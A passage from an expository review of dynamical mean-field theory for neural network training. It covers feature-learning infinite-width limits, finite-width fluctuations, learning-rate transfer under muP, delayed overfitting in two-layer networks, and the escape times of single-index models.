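where $f_\mu$ is the network's output. All weights start as independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The constant $\gamma_0$ is the richness parameter. The learning rate is proportional to $\gamma_0^2N$, so the speed at which the predictions start to change does not depend on $\gamma_0$ or $N$.

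Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, sends signals through the same matrices in reverse. Let $g^\ell_\mu = \gamma_0N\,\partial f_\mu/\partial h^\ell_\mu$, which measures how strongly the output on example $\mu$ depends on each neuron in layer $\ell$. The feature kernel and the gradient kernel of the layer are

$$\Phi^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\frac1N\,\phi(h^\ell_\mu(t))\cdot\phi(h^\ell_\alpha(s)),\qquad G^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\frac1N\,g^\ell_\mu(t)\cdot g^\ell_\alpha(s).$$

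The feature kernel for two photographs is large when mostly the same neurons respond to both. The gradient kernel is large when the network's outputs on both depend on the same neurons in the same way. Both kernels are correlation functions with extra indices for the examples.

Together they determine the tangent kernel, which links training on one example to the output on another. A step on example $\alpha$ changes the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer in proportion to the activity of $j$, the gradient signal at $i$, and the error $\Delta_\alpha$. This affects the output on example $\mu$ to the extent that $\mu$ activates the same neurons below the weights (measured by $\Phi^\ell$) and its output depends on the same neurons above them (measured by $G^{\ell+1}$). Multiplying the two and adding up all layers gives

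$$K_{\mu\alpha}(t)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t)\,\Phi^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,t),\qquad \frac{df_\mu}{dt}=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}K_{\mu\alpha}(t)\,\Delta_\alpha(t).$$

The boundary values are $\Phi^0_{\mu\alpha}=x_\mu\cdot x_\alpha/d$ and $G^{L+1}=1$. When the loss is half the squared error, $\Delta_\alpha$ is the target minus the prediction. The same equation gives the predictions on test examples, because example $\mu$ need not belong to the training set.

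### The equations for a typical neuron

What remains is to find the kernels. As $N$ grows, the neurons in a layer become independent copies of one random process, and the kernels, as averages over many neurons, settle to fixed values. Let $z^\ell_\mu$ be the backward signal that a neuron receives from the layer above, so that $g^\ell_\mu=\phi'(h^\ell_\mu)\,z^\ell_\mu$. A typical neuron then obeys

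$$h^\ell_\mu(t)=u^\ell_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\!ds\sum_{\alpha}\big[A^{\ell-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\big]\,g^\ell_\alpha(s),$$

$$z^\ell_\mu(t)=r^\ell_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\!ds\sum_{\alpha}\big[B^{\ell}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+\Delta_\alpha(s)\,G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\big]\,\phi(h^\ell_\alpha(s)).$$

The noises $u^\ell$ and $r^\ell$ are independent Gaussian processes with mean zero and covariances $\Phi^{\ell-1}$ and $G^{\ell+1}$. They represent signals arriving through the random initial weights, $u^\ell$ from the layer below and $r^\ell$ from the layer above. The terms with $\Delta_\alpha$ describe what the network has learned. Each error on example $\alpha$ shifts a neuron's incoming weights, which changes the neuron's input on example $\mu$ if the layer below responds similarly to the two examples.

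The functions $A$ and $B$ are response functions:

$$A^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\frac{1}{\gamma_0}\Big\langle\frac{\partial\phi(h^\ell_\mu(t))}{\partial r^\ell_\alpha(s)}\Big\rangle,\qquad B^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\frac{1}{\gamma_0}\Big\langle\frac{\partial g^{\ell+1}_\mu(t)}{\partial u^{\ell+1}_\alpha(s)}\Big\rangle.$$

The functions $A$ and $B$ arise because the forward and backward passes share their initial weights. A neuron's backward signal slightly changes how all $N$ neurons in the layer below develop, and their changed activity returns to the neuron through the same weights. These $N$ small effects add up, as in the earlier argument about adding one more component to a large system. $A$ describes this loop through the layer below, and $B$ describes the corresponding loop through the layer above. A network with a single hidden layer has neither, because its inputs do not respond to training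 and its output weights feed only one output.

The kernels are averages over the process that they define, which closes the system:

$$\Phi^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\langle\phi(h^\ell_\mu(t))\,\phi(h^\ell_\alpha(s))\rangle,\qquad G^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\langle g^\ell_\mu(t)\,g^\ell_\alpha(s)\rangle .$$

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive these equations, without a rigorous proof, using a path integral, a method from physics that averages over all starting weights. It gives the kernels a probability proportional to $e^{NS}$, where $N$ is the width and the function $S$ does not depend on $N$. As $N$ grows, the probability concentrates at the point where $S$ is stationary, and the DMFT equations are the conditions for $S$ to be stationary.

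### From lazy training to feature learning

In the lazy limit, where $\gamma_0$ goes to zero, both integrals vanish and leave $h=u$ and $z=r$. The neurons' inputs are then Gaussian, and the kernels stay at their starting values, which one can calculate layer by layer from the network's inputs. In deep linear networks, the relative change in the tangent kernel is of order $L\gamma_0^2$ when $\gamma_0$ is small, so deeper networks leave the lazy regime at smaller $\gamma_0$.

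One case with feature learning is simple enough to solve by hand. Take a single hidden layer without a nonlinearity and one training example with target 1, whose input has squared length $d$. For a typical neuron, $h$ and $z$ start as independent Gaussian variables $h_0$ and $z_0$ with variance 1, and each grows in proportion to the other:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\gamma_0\Delta\,z,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=\gamma_0\Delta\,h .$$

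With $\tau(t)=\gamma_0\int_0^t\Delta(s)\,ds$, the solution is $h=h_0\cosh\tau+z_0\sinh\tau$ and $z=z_0\cosh\tau+h_0\sinh\tau$. The prediction is $f=\langle hz\rangle/\gamma_0=\sinh(2\tau)/\gamma_0$, and the tangent kernel is $K=\langle h^2\rangle+\langle z^2\rangle=2\cosh(2\tau)$. Eliminating $\tau$ gives

$$K=2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2f^2},\qquad \frac{df}{dt}=K\,(1-f),$$

in agreement with the formula of Bordelon and Pehlevan for this case.

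In the lazy limit, $K$ stays at 2 and the error falls to 1% at time 2.30. With $\gamma_0=3$, $K$ grows from 2 to about 6.3 and the error reaches 1% at time 0.97. Under the output formula, the average of $hz$ must rise from zero to $\gamma_0$ to produce an output of 1. A larger $\gamma_0$ therefore makes every neuron change more, and the larger weights speed up learning.

When the same network is trained on several examples with perpendicular inputs, its features change only according to the labels. The hidden-layer features of two examples become more similar if their labels have the same sign and less similar if the signs are opposite. The feature kernel of a lazy network would not show this grouping.

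### Solving the equations by sampling

For deep linear networks, the kernels satisfy matrix equations that need no sampling. For nonlinear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan adapt the usual cycle of guessing, simulating and averaging:

1. Guess $\Phi$, $G$, $A$ and $B$ for every layer.
2. Compute the tangent kernel from $\Phi$ and $G$, and use it to calculate the predictions and errors throughout training.
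3. In each layer, draw many random pairs of noises $u$ and $r$ with the guessed covariances. Solve the neuron equations for each pair to get a sample of trajectories $h$ and $z$.
4. Average over the sample to get new estimates of $\Phi$ and $G$. Differentiate the trajectories with respect to the noises and average again to get $A$ and $B$.
5. Move every kernel part of the way towards its new estimate, and go back to step 2 until the kernels stop changing.

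In experiments on deep networks, each round moved the kernels 60% of the way to their new estimates. This partial update combines samples from several rounds, so each round can use fewer samples. A network with three hidden layers took about 15 rounds.

The equations take a lot of time and memory to solve because the kernels are large. Each kernel is a table with one row and one column for every combination of a training example and a time step. With $n$ examples and $T$ steps, the table has $n^2T^2$ entries, and multiplying two such tables takes time of order $n^3T^3$.

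| Method | Memory | Time to compute the kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network of width $N$ | $N^2$ | $nN^2T$ |
| Lazy limit (fixed kernel) | $n^2$ | $n^2$ |
| Leading correction for small $\gamma_0$ | $n^4T$ | $n^4T$ |
| Full DMFT | $n^2T^2$ | $n^3T^3$ |

For ten examples and 100 steps, a kernel has a million entries, which a laptop can handle. For 50,000 examples and 1,000 steps, it has 2.5 quadrillion, or about ten petabytes at four bytes per entry. Solving the full DMFT equations takes less computation than training a network only if the width is much greater than $nT$, which is 50 million in the second example. For most realistic tasks, training a very wide network therefore takes less computation than solving the equations.

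### How well the theory matches trained networks

In their main test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons and hyperbolic-tangent activations on ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The DMFT reproduced the loss curves for several values of $\gamma_0$, the distribution of the neurons' inputs before and after training, and the kernels of all layers. They then varied the width and measured the cosine similarity between predicted and actual kernels, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The similarity came close to 1 at about 500 neurons per layer. At smaller widths, the predictions were least accurate for the feature kernels in the last layers and the gradient kernels in the first layers, because random deviations accumulate as features pass forward through the network and gradients pass backward.

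Simpler theories do worse once features change. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested three of them against a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained on 100 examples at $\gamma_0=1$. One kept the tangent kernel fixed. Another set $A$ and $B$ to zero, as if the backward pass used separate random weights. The third kept only the leading correction for small $\gamma_0$. None of them matched the network's loss curve, while the full equations remained accurate over a wide range of $\gamma_0$. The failure of the theory without $A$ and $B$ shows that the feedback loops have a sizeable effect in deep networks.

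All of these tests used tiny training sets. For a more realistic test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, on two classes of CIFAR-10. Solving the DMFT equations would have taken too much computation, so they instead tested whether networks of different widths learn in the same way when they share the same $\gamma_0$, as the theory predicts. Networks with 250 and 500 filters per layer followed nearly the same test-loss and test-error curves. The curves also agreed in a deeper version, but the feature kernels of the later layers depended more on width. These results support the existence of a common limit, but they do not check whether the equations predict its values correctly.

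### The same limit from Tensor Programs

Two years earlier, in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) had rigorously derived this limit with a different technique, Tensor Programs, which writes training as a sequence of matrix multiplications and operations on single neurons. A general theorem then gives the distribution of a typical neuron after each operation, including the correlations that arise when a matrix and its transpose both appear. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the two descriptions term by term and found that they give the same random process when $\gamma_0=1$.

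Tensor Programs provide the proof, but computing the limit exactly takes time exponential in the number of steps, whereas the sampling procedure for the DMFT equations takes polynomial time. Yang and Hu work in discrete time throughout. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's discrete-time version, the predictions come from sums over earlier steps involving $\Phi^L$ and an extra response function $A^L$, and the tangent kernel alone no longer determines them.

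The proof makes mild assumptions. The activation function must have a generalised second derivative that grows no faster than a polynomial, and the derivative of the loss must be continuous. The exact ReLU fails the first condition because its slope jumps at zero.

Yang and Hu also classified the infinite-width limits that can be reached by scaling the weights, the starting variances and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some scalings make training diverge, and others keep it from making any progress. Every remaining scaling leads either to a limit in which features change or to a lazy limit with a fixed kernel. The default scaling in common software belongs to the lazy group, because its learning rate must shrink like $1/N$ to keep training from diverging. Yang and Hu proposed instead the maximal update parameterisation (μP), in which every layer changes as much as it can without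 instability. Keeping $\gamma_0$ fixed as the width grows is equivalent to μP.

Researchers tested the feature-learning limit on two tasks where they could compute it exactly: Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors, and recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. In both, the infinitely wide feature-learning network did better than the lazy limit and better than finite networks, which approached its performance as they grew. The word vectors for American cities and states were practically random in the lazy limit, but separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

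### Other architectures and learning rules

Much of the derivation does not depend on the details of the network. Bordelon and Pehlevan extend it to networks with layers of different widths, networks with several outputs, and convolutional networks. They also extend it to several changes to the training rule, including momentum, which makes the errors $\Delta_\alpha(s)$ enter the neuron equations through a weighted average over earlier times.

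Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, makes the contrast between the regimes clearer. In the lazy limit, weight decay eventually drives both the tangent kernel and the output of a ReLU network to zero. With a large enough $\gamma_0$, feature learning counteracts the decay and training ends at a useful solution. ReLU networks of width 1,000 behaved as the equations predict. If random noise is added as well, the influence of the starting weights fades exponentially. It remains open whether the final state of such a network depends on which goes to infinity first, training time or width.

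The theory also covers learning rules that neuroscientists consider more plausible for the brain, such as rules that send errors back through a separate set of random weights. Using separate weights removes the feedback through shared starting weights. The table that replaces the tangent kernel may not be symmetric, so training on one example can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

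Residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, allow the depth to grow without bound as well. If $L$ blocks each add an independent random contribution, scaling each contribution by $1/\sqrt L$ keeps the total bounded. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) uses this factor to obtain an infinite-depth limit for linear residual networks. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) treats nonlinear ones in a different limit. Earlier mean-field theories of residual networks let the width inside each block grow while the signal between blocks kept a fixed dimension. In practice the two grow together, and the random fluctuations in each block then do not shrink. The 2026 paper shows that training the whole network still approaches a simple limit, gradient descent on a differential equation in which depth plays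 the role of time. DMFT covers a broader range of architectures and scalings, including some in which randomness remains in the infinite-depth limit.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, also consist of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear operations, so Yang and Hu's method applies to them in principle. However, a limit for a fixed number of examples and steps is of little use for understanding a language model that trains on trillions of words.

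### Networks of finite width

At finite width, the kernels vary from one random initialization to the next. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate this variation from the curvature of $S$ around its stationary point. The calculation accounts for both the random variation each layer would have by itself and how a disturbance in one kernel spreads to the other kernels and to the predictions. The variances are proportional to $1/N$.

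The network with one hidden layer and one training example shows the mechanism. In the lazy limit, the tangent kernel $K$ of a finite network stays constant during training, but it differs from 2 by a random amount with standard deviation $2/\sqrt N$. The error $e^{-Kt}$ therefore has a standard deviation across networks of about $2te^{-2t}/\sqrt N$, ignoring the random initial output. For 256 neurons, this peaks at about 0.023 at $t=1/2$, when the average error is 0.37. It then shrinks to zero because all the networks eventually fit the example.

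Bordelon and Pehlevan confirmed this pattern in the feature-learning regime with 1,000 networks of 256 hyperbolic-tangent neurons, each trained on a single example. The scatter of the training error rose and then fell. On a test example, some scatter remained at the end, but less in networks with a larger $\gamma_0$. Feature learning thus brought the finite networks closer to the infinite-width prediction. In four-layer linear networks, a larger $\gamma_0$ raised the peak scatter of the training error but made the final kernels more precise relative to their size.

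More training examples make the approximation worse. Each of the $n$ errors fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt N$, so the sum of their squares gains a contribution of order $n/N$. With 1,000 neurons, this is about 1% for ten examples and of order one for a thousand. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that, in a two-layer linear network, the leading correction stops being accurate when $n$ becomes comparable to $N$. The corrections also take far more computation than the DMFT itself, because in general they require a table with $n^4T^4$ entries, which is a trillion for ten examples and 100 steps.

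Finite width can slow learning as well as cause random scatter. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight six-layer convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10. Averaging the eight networks' predictions removed much of the scatter, but the narrower networks still learned more slowly. The difference in speed was proportional to $1/N$ for wide networks and departed from this rule at around 100 filters per layer. When they rescaled time to correct for the difference, the averaged training curves coincided, so a narrow network behaved much like a slower wide one with extra noise. Large steps did not necessarily make finite networks less predictable, and in a small example the scatter decreased near the edge of stability.

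### When data and training time grow with the network

An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed training set perfectly, so the infinite-width limit cannot show what happens when a model is too small for its data. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) describes the limit as accurate for wide convolutional networks on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but too optimistic when the amount of data is large compared with the model, as it is for large language models.

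The infinite-width limit can also leave out effects that appear only after long training. Yang and Hu mention an earlier model in which a large learning rate moves a network out of the lazy regime, but only after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width. The infinite-width limit at any fixed time therefore excludes this change. Because logarithms grow slowly, a real network could reach such a time within an ordinary training run.

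The 2025 theory of deep linear networks removes the restriction on data. Width $N$, number of examples $n$ and input dimension $d$ grow together at fixed ratios $N/d=\nu$ and $n/d=\delta$, and the data and starting weights are random. Because the network has no nonlinearities, one can sum the contributions of all training examples before passing them through the layers. The correlation and response functions are then indexed only by two times, not by examples, so the tables shrink from $nT$ rows to $T$.

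In this theory the test loss of a noiseless task has three parts: the error that would remain after averaging the predictions over many random starts and data sets, a term from limited width with a factor of $1/(\nu\gamma_0^2)$, and a term from limited data with a factor of $1/\delta$. Limited width and limited data also affect the first part, because they slow training. This matches the slower learning of narrow convolutional networks, which averaging did not remove. The theory describes linear networks, which can only compute linear functions of their input, however deep they are. It also still requires the number of steps to stay fixed as the network grows.

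### Learning rates that carry over between widths

The main practical use of the infinite-width theory has been in choosing learning rates. Finding the best rate for a large model by trial and error would require many expensive training runs, so developers prefer to tune a small model and reuse its rate. This works if the best rate hardly depends on width, a property called learning-rate transfer. Under the usual scaling, the size of each update relative to the weights changes with width, so developers have to retune at every size. μP keeps this ratio constant, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains.

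The hand-solved example roughly shows why this helps. Near the end of training, the largest stable step is $2/K$, and if the earlier steps were small, $K$ has grown to $2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2}$. With $\gamma_0=3$, the limit is about 0.32. In μP, $\gamma_0$ is the same at every width, so the limit is too. In the scaling that leads to the lazy regime, $\gamma_0$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. If it is 3 at a width of 100, it is 0.3 at a width of 10,000, and the largest stable step rises to 0.96. A learning rate tuned on the small network would then be about three times too small for the large one.

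Bordelon and Pehlevan's deep linear theory shows the same contrast for whole training runs. With μP, the best learning rate stays approximately constant as $\nu$ increases, and wider networks reach a lower loss. With the lazy scaling, the best rate increases with width. The theory also reproduces transfer between residual networks of different depths when each block carries the factor $1/\sqrt L$.

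*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate transfers across widths in linear networks of any depth. It defines the best rate as the one that gives the lowest training loss after a fixed number of steps, and shows that under μP this rate converges to a nonzero constant as the width grows. The best rate does not transfer under the standard and lazy scalings. For nonlinear networks, the existence of an infinite-width limit makes transfer plausible but does not prove it, because the limit does not show how quickly the best rate converges. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the infinite-width limits to adaptive optimisers, which practitioners use far more often than plain gradient descent.

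Lauditi and colleagues look for the cause of transfer in the weight matrices. Each matrix has singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. At the start of training, these fill a continuous band. Every training step adds one simple pattern to the matrix for each example in the batch, and a pattern that becomes strong enough produces a singular value outside the band. These outliers encode what the layer has learned. Because the network computes the patterns using the original matrix, they are not independent of it, which violates an assumption of standard random-matrix theory. Lauditi and colleagues therefore use the correlation and response functions from DMFT to calculate when each outlier appears and how it moves.

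In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the band stayed in place, and the outliers moved nearly the same way at widths from 256 to 2,048. The largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel limits the step size, so Lauditi and colleagues argue that transfer requires this eigenvalue to evolve the same way at every width. In deep linear networks it does so under μP, but under the lazy scaling the outliers depend strongly on width.

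In tasks with very many possible outputs, such as language modelling or sorting images into ImageNet's many classes, training reshapes the whole band instead of producing a few outliers. Lauditi and colleagues reproduce this in a linear model whose number of outputs grows with its width, and find that the edge of the band still converges once the network is wide enough. Transfer may therefore still work in such tasks, even though the simple explanation for it fails. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, and that extending it further requires adjusting the weight decay.

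## Two-layer networks trained for a long time

The results so far fix the amount of training first and then let the network or the data set grow. Networks are often trained for much longer than these results cover, long enough to start fitting label noise. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, use DMFT to calculate when this overfitting begins. They find that a two-layer network with small starting output weights learns its task first and overfits much later, after a delay that grows with the number of neurons. Most of the calculation is heuristic, and it applies only to tasks that the network can begin to learn without a long search.

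### The network and the order of limits

The network has $m$ hidden neurons and the output

$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each vector of input weights $w_i$ keeps length 1 throughout training, while the output weights $a_i$ can grow. The inputs $x$ have $d$ independent Gaussian entries of unit variance. The label is $\varphi(u\cdot x)$ plus noise with standard deviation $\tau$, so it depends on $x$ only through the component along one direction $u$. This is called a single-index model. To predict the label well, the network has to turn its weight vectors towards $u$, and $v = u\cdot w_i$ measures their alignment with it. At a random start, $v$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size.

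The network has $md$ input weights, so $n$ examples give it $\alpha = n/(md)$ examples per weight. Montanari and Urbani often use $\alpha = 0.3$, which means more than three weights per example, enough to fit labels that are pure noise.

Montanari and Urbani first let $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with $m$ fixed, which gives DMFT equations for $m$ neurons that are valid up to any fixed time. They then let $m$ grow at fixed $\alpha$ and study how the solutions behave at times that grow with $m$. A time of order $m$ is very long for the network, but the equations still apply because it stays fixed as $n$ and $d$ go to infinity. The number of examples per input dimension, $\delta = \alpha m$, grows with the width. At $\alpha = 0.3$, it is 30 for a network of 100 neurons and 300 for a network of 1,000.

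### A Gaussian stand-in for the neurons

The DMFT equations for the exact network are hard to analyse at large $m$, so Montanari and Urbani simplify the model. The error on one training example is a random function of the weights, because the example is random. They replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The activation then enters only through

$$h(q) = \langle\sigma(G_1)\,\sigma(G_2)\rangle,$$

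where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation $q$. A similar function $\hat\varphi(v)$, the average of $\sigma(G_1)\varphi(G_2)$ at correlation $v$, describes how well a neuron with alignment $v$ matches the target.

For any given weights, the replacement leaves the test loss unchanged because this loss depends only on means and covariances, but the replacement can change the path that training takes. It also makes the equations close on the correlation and response functions, as they do for the spherical $p$-spin model, so a computer can step them forward in time without repeated guessing and sampling. If all neurons start with the same output weight and random directions, they stay statistically alike, and a few functions describe the whole network.

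### Why overfitting needs large output weights

Bartlett's 1996 theorem limits how well such a network can fit random labels. The limit is proportional to the average size of the output weights times $\sqrt{d/n}$, which equals $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$. To fit noise of size $\tau$, the output weights must therefore be at least of order $\tau\sqrt m$. A network that starts with smaller output weights cannot overfit until they grow.

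Let $a = \gamma\sqrt m$. When the output weights are fixed, gradient flow brings the training loss to zero only if $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma^*$, which rises with the number of examples per weight. Montanari and Urbani locate the threshold numerically by finding the value of $\gamma$ at which the time needed to fit the data diverges.

The comparison is between a lazy initialization, whose output weights are already of order $\sqrt m$, and a mean-field initialization, whose output weights are of order 1.

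| Time | Lazy start | Mean-field start |
|---|---|---|
| Order $1/m$ | Learns the linear part of the target | Almost no change |
| Order 1 | Fits noise, test loss constant | Learns the target, both losses fall together |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Little further change | Output weights grow, losses stay close |
| Order $m$ | If $\gamma$ started below $\gamma^*$, fits the remaining noise and test loss rises | Fits noise and loses the target direction |

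### Starting with large output weights

One example in the paper uses $h(q) = 0.9q + 0.5q^2$, a target function equal to the activation, $\tau = 0.3$ and an initial $\gamma = 1$. The term $0.9q$ comes from the linear part of the activation and $0.5q^2$ from its curved part.

In a time of order $1/m$, the weight vectors move by only about $1/\sqrt m$. Because the output weights are so large, this is enough for the network to learn the linear part of the target. Half the mean squared error, on training and test data alike, then levels off at

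$$\tfrac12\,(0.09 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.545 .$$

The 0.09 comes from label noise. One 0.5 comes from the curved part of the target, which the network has not learned, and the other comes from the random curved output the neurons had from the start. A perfect model would reach 0.045.

At times of order 1, the weight vectors turn through large angles, so training is no longer strictly lazy, but they turn in directions orthogonal to $u$. In this example, the training loss falls to zero while the test loss stays at 0.545. The curved part of the target acts as extra label noise, raising the total noise variance from 0.09 to 0.59. This makes the threshold $\gamma^*$ about 2.6 times as high as with the label noise alone.

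If $\gamma$ starts below the threshold $\gamma^*$, the training loss first plateaus above zero. The output weights then grow over a time of order $m$ until $\gamma$ reaches roughly $\gamma^*$ and the network fits every label. Training therefore ends with about the smallest output weights that allow a perfect fit.

With this initialization, when the activation has a quadratic part, solving the equations gives a lower final test loss at moderate widths than in the limit of large $m$. Montanari and Urbani suggest that the alignment, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$, is still large enough in a narrower network for it to learn some of the target's quadratic part. Earlier experiments found a similar pattern in real networks.

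### Starting with small output weights

With the mean-field start, the equations at times of order 1 reduce to two ordinary differential equations:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \alpha a\,(1-v^2)\big[\hat\varphi'(v) - a\,v\,h'(v^2)\big],\qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \alpha\big[\hat\varphi(v) - a\,h(v^2)\big].$$

The terms with $\hat\varphi$ pull each neuron towards the target, and the terms with $h$ subtract what the other neurons already contribute. The equations have no memory term and are those of the distribution-of-neurons theory for this task. Training and test loss are equal. In the example, $v$ and $a$ both approach 1 and the loss approaches 0.045, about a twelfth of the loss reached from the lazy start.

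This stage ends because the next correction in $1/m$ adds a slow upward drift, proportional to $t/m$, to the output weights. The drift is negligible at times of order 1, but by a time of order $m$ it is as large as the weights, and the two equations no longer hold. In numerical solutions of the full equations, the output weights then grow to order $\sqrt m$, the training loss goes to zero, and the alignment $v$ shrinks to order $1/\sqrt m$. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". The large output weights make up for the small alignment on the linear part of the target, but the network loses the rest, and its test loss rises to that of a method with fixed features. The solutions do not determine how quickly this transition happens once it has begun.

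Training on pure noise adds a stage at times of order $\sqrt m$. Before this stage, the network learns to output almost zero, and its weight vectors barely move. During it, the weight vectors turn through large angles and the output weights change by an amount of order 1, but the training loss hardly changes. Each neuron moves like a separate spherical spin glass, connected to the others only through their common output weight $a$. Afterwards $a$ grows roughly like $t/\sqrt m$, so it reaches $\sqrt m$, the size needed to fit noise, at a time of order $m$.

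### When to stop

Once $\gamma$ starts to change, it changes much more slowly than everything else. At each moment, the other quantities settle to roughly the values they would have if the output weights were fixed at their current size. Montanari and Urbani checked this by plotting the training loss against $\gamma$ instead of time. For wide networks, the curves from both kinds of initialization come close to the curve for constant output weights, but whether they agree exactly in the limit is an open question.

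The gap between training and test loss therefore depends mainly on the current size of the output weights. With mean-field initialization, the network learns the target long before its output weights are large enough to fit noise. Stopping between these two points gives the best test loss. Early stopping limits overfitting here, as it does in linear models, but it also preserves the learned features, which longer training would destroy.

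At fixed $\alpha$, overfitting starts later in larger networks, but a network with ten times as many neurons also gets ten times as much data. The comparison therefore does not show that adding neurons delays overfitting on a given data set.

### Simulations and proofs

Montanari and Urbani trained real two-layer networks with SGD, without the Gaussian replacement. On pure noise with $\tau = 0.6$ and output weights that started at 1, the equations matched the growth of the output weights and the fall of the training loss, in size as well as shape. When they plotted $a/\sqrt m$ against $t/m$, the results for different widths fell approximately on one curve. They also compared the theory with networks with 200 inputs trained on a single-index task, and report that the theory captures their behaviour well. All these tests use Gaussian inputs, so they provide little evidence about data with more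 structure.

The proofs cover much shorter times than the heuristic calculation. One proof applies to the original network with a bounded activation and shows that the output weights grow at most linearly in time. From the mean-field start, the gap between test and training loss is then at most a constant times $(1+t)^2/\sqrt m$, so overfitting cannot begin before a time of about $m^{1/4}$. For 10,000 neurons, that is about 10, ignoring constants, whereas the heuristic calculation gives a time of order 10,000. The other proof shows that the two differential equations stay accurate up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$.

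The rest of the analysis is heuristic, including the arguments that the network overfits at times of order $m$ and unlearns features. Montanari and Urbani use methods from physics to derive the DMFT equations for the Gaussian model. They then guess the form of the solution at large $m$ for each range of times, check that it satisfies the equations to leading order, and compare it with numerical solutions.

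### Escapes that take about log *d* steps

The example works because its target has a linear part, which makes $\hat\varphi'(0)$ positive, so the alignment starts to grow at once, even from exactly zero. Phase retrieval, by contrast, recovers a signal from measurements that have lost their sign, so the target can be $\varphi(z) = z^2$. Then $\hat\varphi'(0) = 0$, and if $v$ is zero it stays zero.

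A real network starts with an alignment $v$ near $1/\sqrt d$. Suppose each training step increases $v$ by 10%. With $d = 10{,}000$, $v$ starts at about 0.01 and takes about 48 steps to reach order 1, and with $d = 10^8$ it takes about 97. The escape time grows like $\log d$, which is modest in practice but exceeds any fixed number of steps as $d$ goes to infinity. DMFT takes $d$ to infinity before letting the number of steps grow, so it sets the starting alignment to zero and predicts that the network never learns. Changing the step size does not help, because the discrete-time equations have the same problem.

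Han (2025), in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent*, gets past this obstacle when examples greatly outnumber input dimensions. The model is a single neuron, and the loss need not be convex. Han compares gradient descent on the actual data with gradient descent on the average loss over all possible Gaussian data, from the same starting point. The second path is much simpler. Each step shrinks or stretches the current weights and adds a multiple of the true signal, so two numbers per step describe it. The distance between the two paths is at most of order

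$$\frac{M_k}{\sqrt{\min(d,\delta)}}$$

after $k$ steps, up to powers of $\log d$.

How long the bound stays useful depends on the factor $M_k$, which measures how errors build up. In general $M_k$ can grow exponentially with $k$, so the bound is useful for about $\varepsilon\log d$ steps, for a small constant $\varepsilon$. No general result can do much better, because non-convex gradient descent may diverge soon afterwards. But if the simpler path converges, Han can bound $M_k$ by tracking that path's progress, and the comparison can then hold for the whole run, including a long initial search. The starting alignment of $1/\sqrt d$ stays in the calculation throughout.

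The result holds for inputs with independent entries that satisfy some technical conditions, and the entries need not be Gaussian. For phase retrieval from a random start, Han proves that the distribution of the inputs does not matter if $\delta$ is much larger than $d$ (far more than $d^2$ examples). Simulations with fewer examples suggest that it sometimes matters. Over a fixed number of steps and at large $\delta$, Han's description agrees with DMFT, whose noise and memory terms become small in this regime. Finding conditions under which DMFT is valid for long times at fixed $\delta$ remains an open problem.

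One way to avoid the problem is to start with some alignment. A spectral initialisation estimates the signal from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, so $v$ does not vanish as $d$ grows. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (2025) develops a DMFT for this kind of initialisation and applies it to noiseless phase retrieval as an example. Escape may also take only a small part of the total training time. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (2025) studies phase retrieval with inputs whose variances follow a power law, and proves that gradient flow escapes within a time of order $\log d$ but then converges slowly because low-variance directions take long to learn.

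### Predicting the escape from the curvature

Many tasks depend on several directions in the input space, and training may find some faster than others. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study such multi-index models with $n/d$ fixed. They call a direction hard if knowing the label doesn't change the average input along it, even when the inputs along the other relevant directions are known. For a generic target that depends on $z_1$ and $z_2$ symmetrically, the sum $z_1+z_2$ is easy and the difference $z_1-z_2$ is hard, because swapping the two inputs flips the sign of the difference but leaves the label unchanged.

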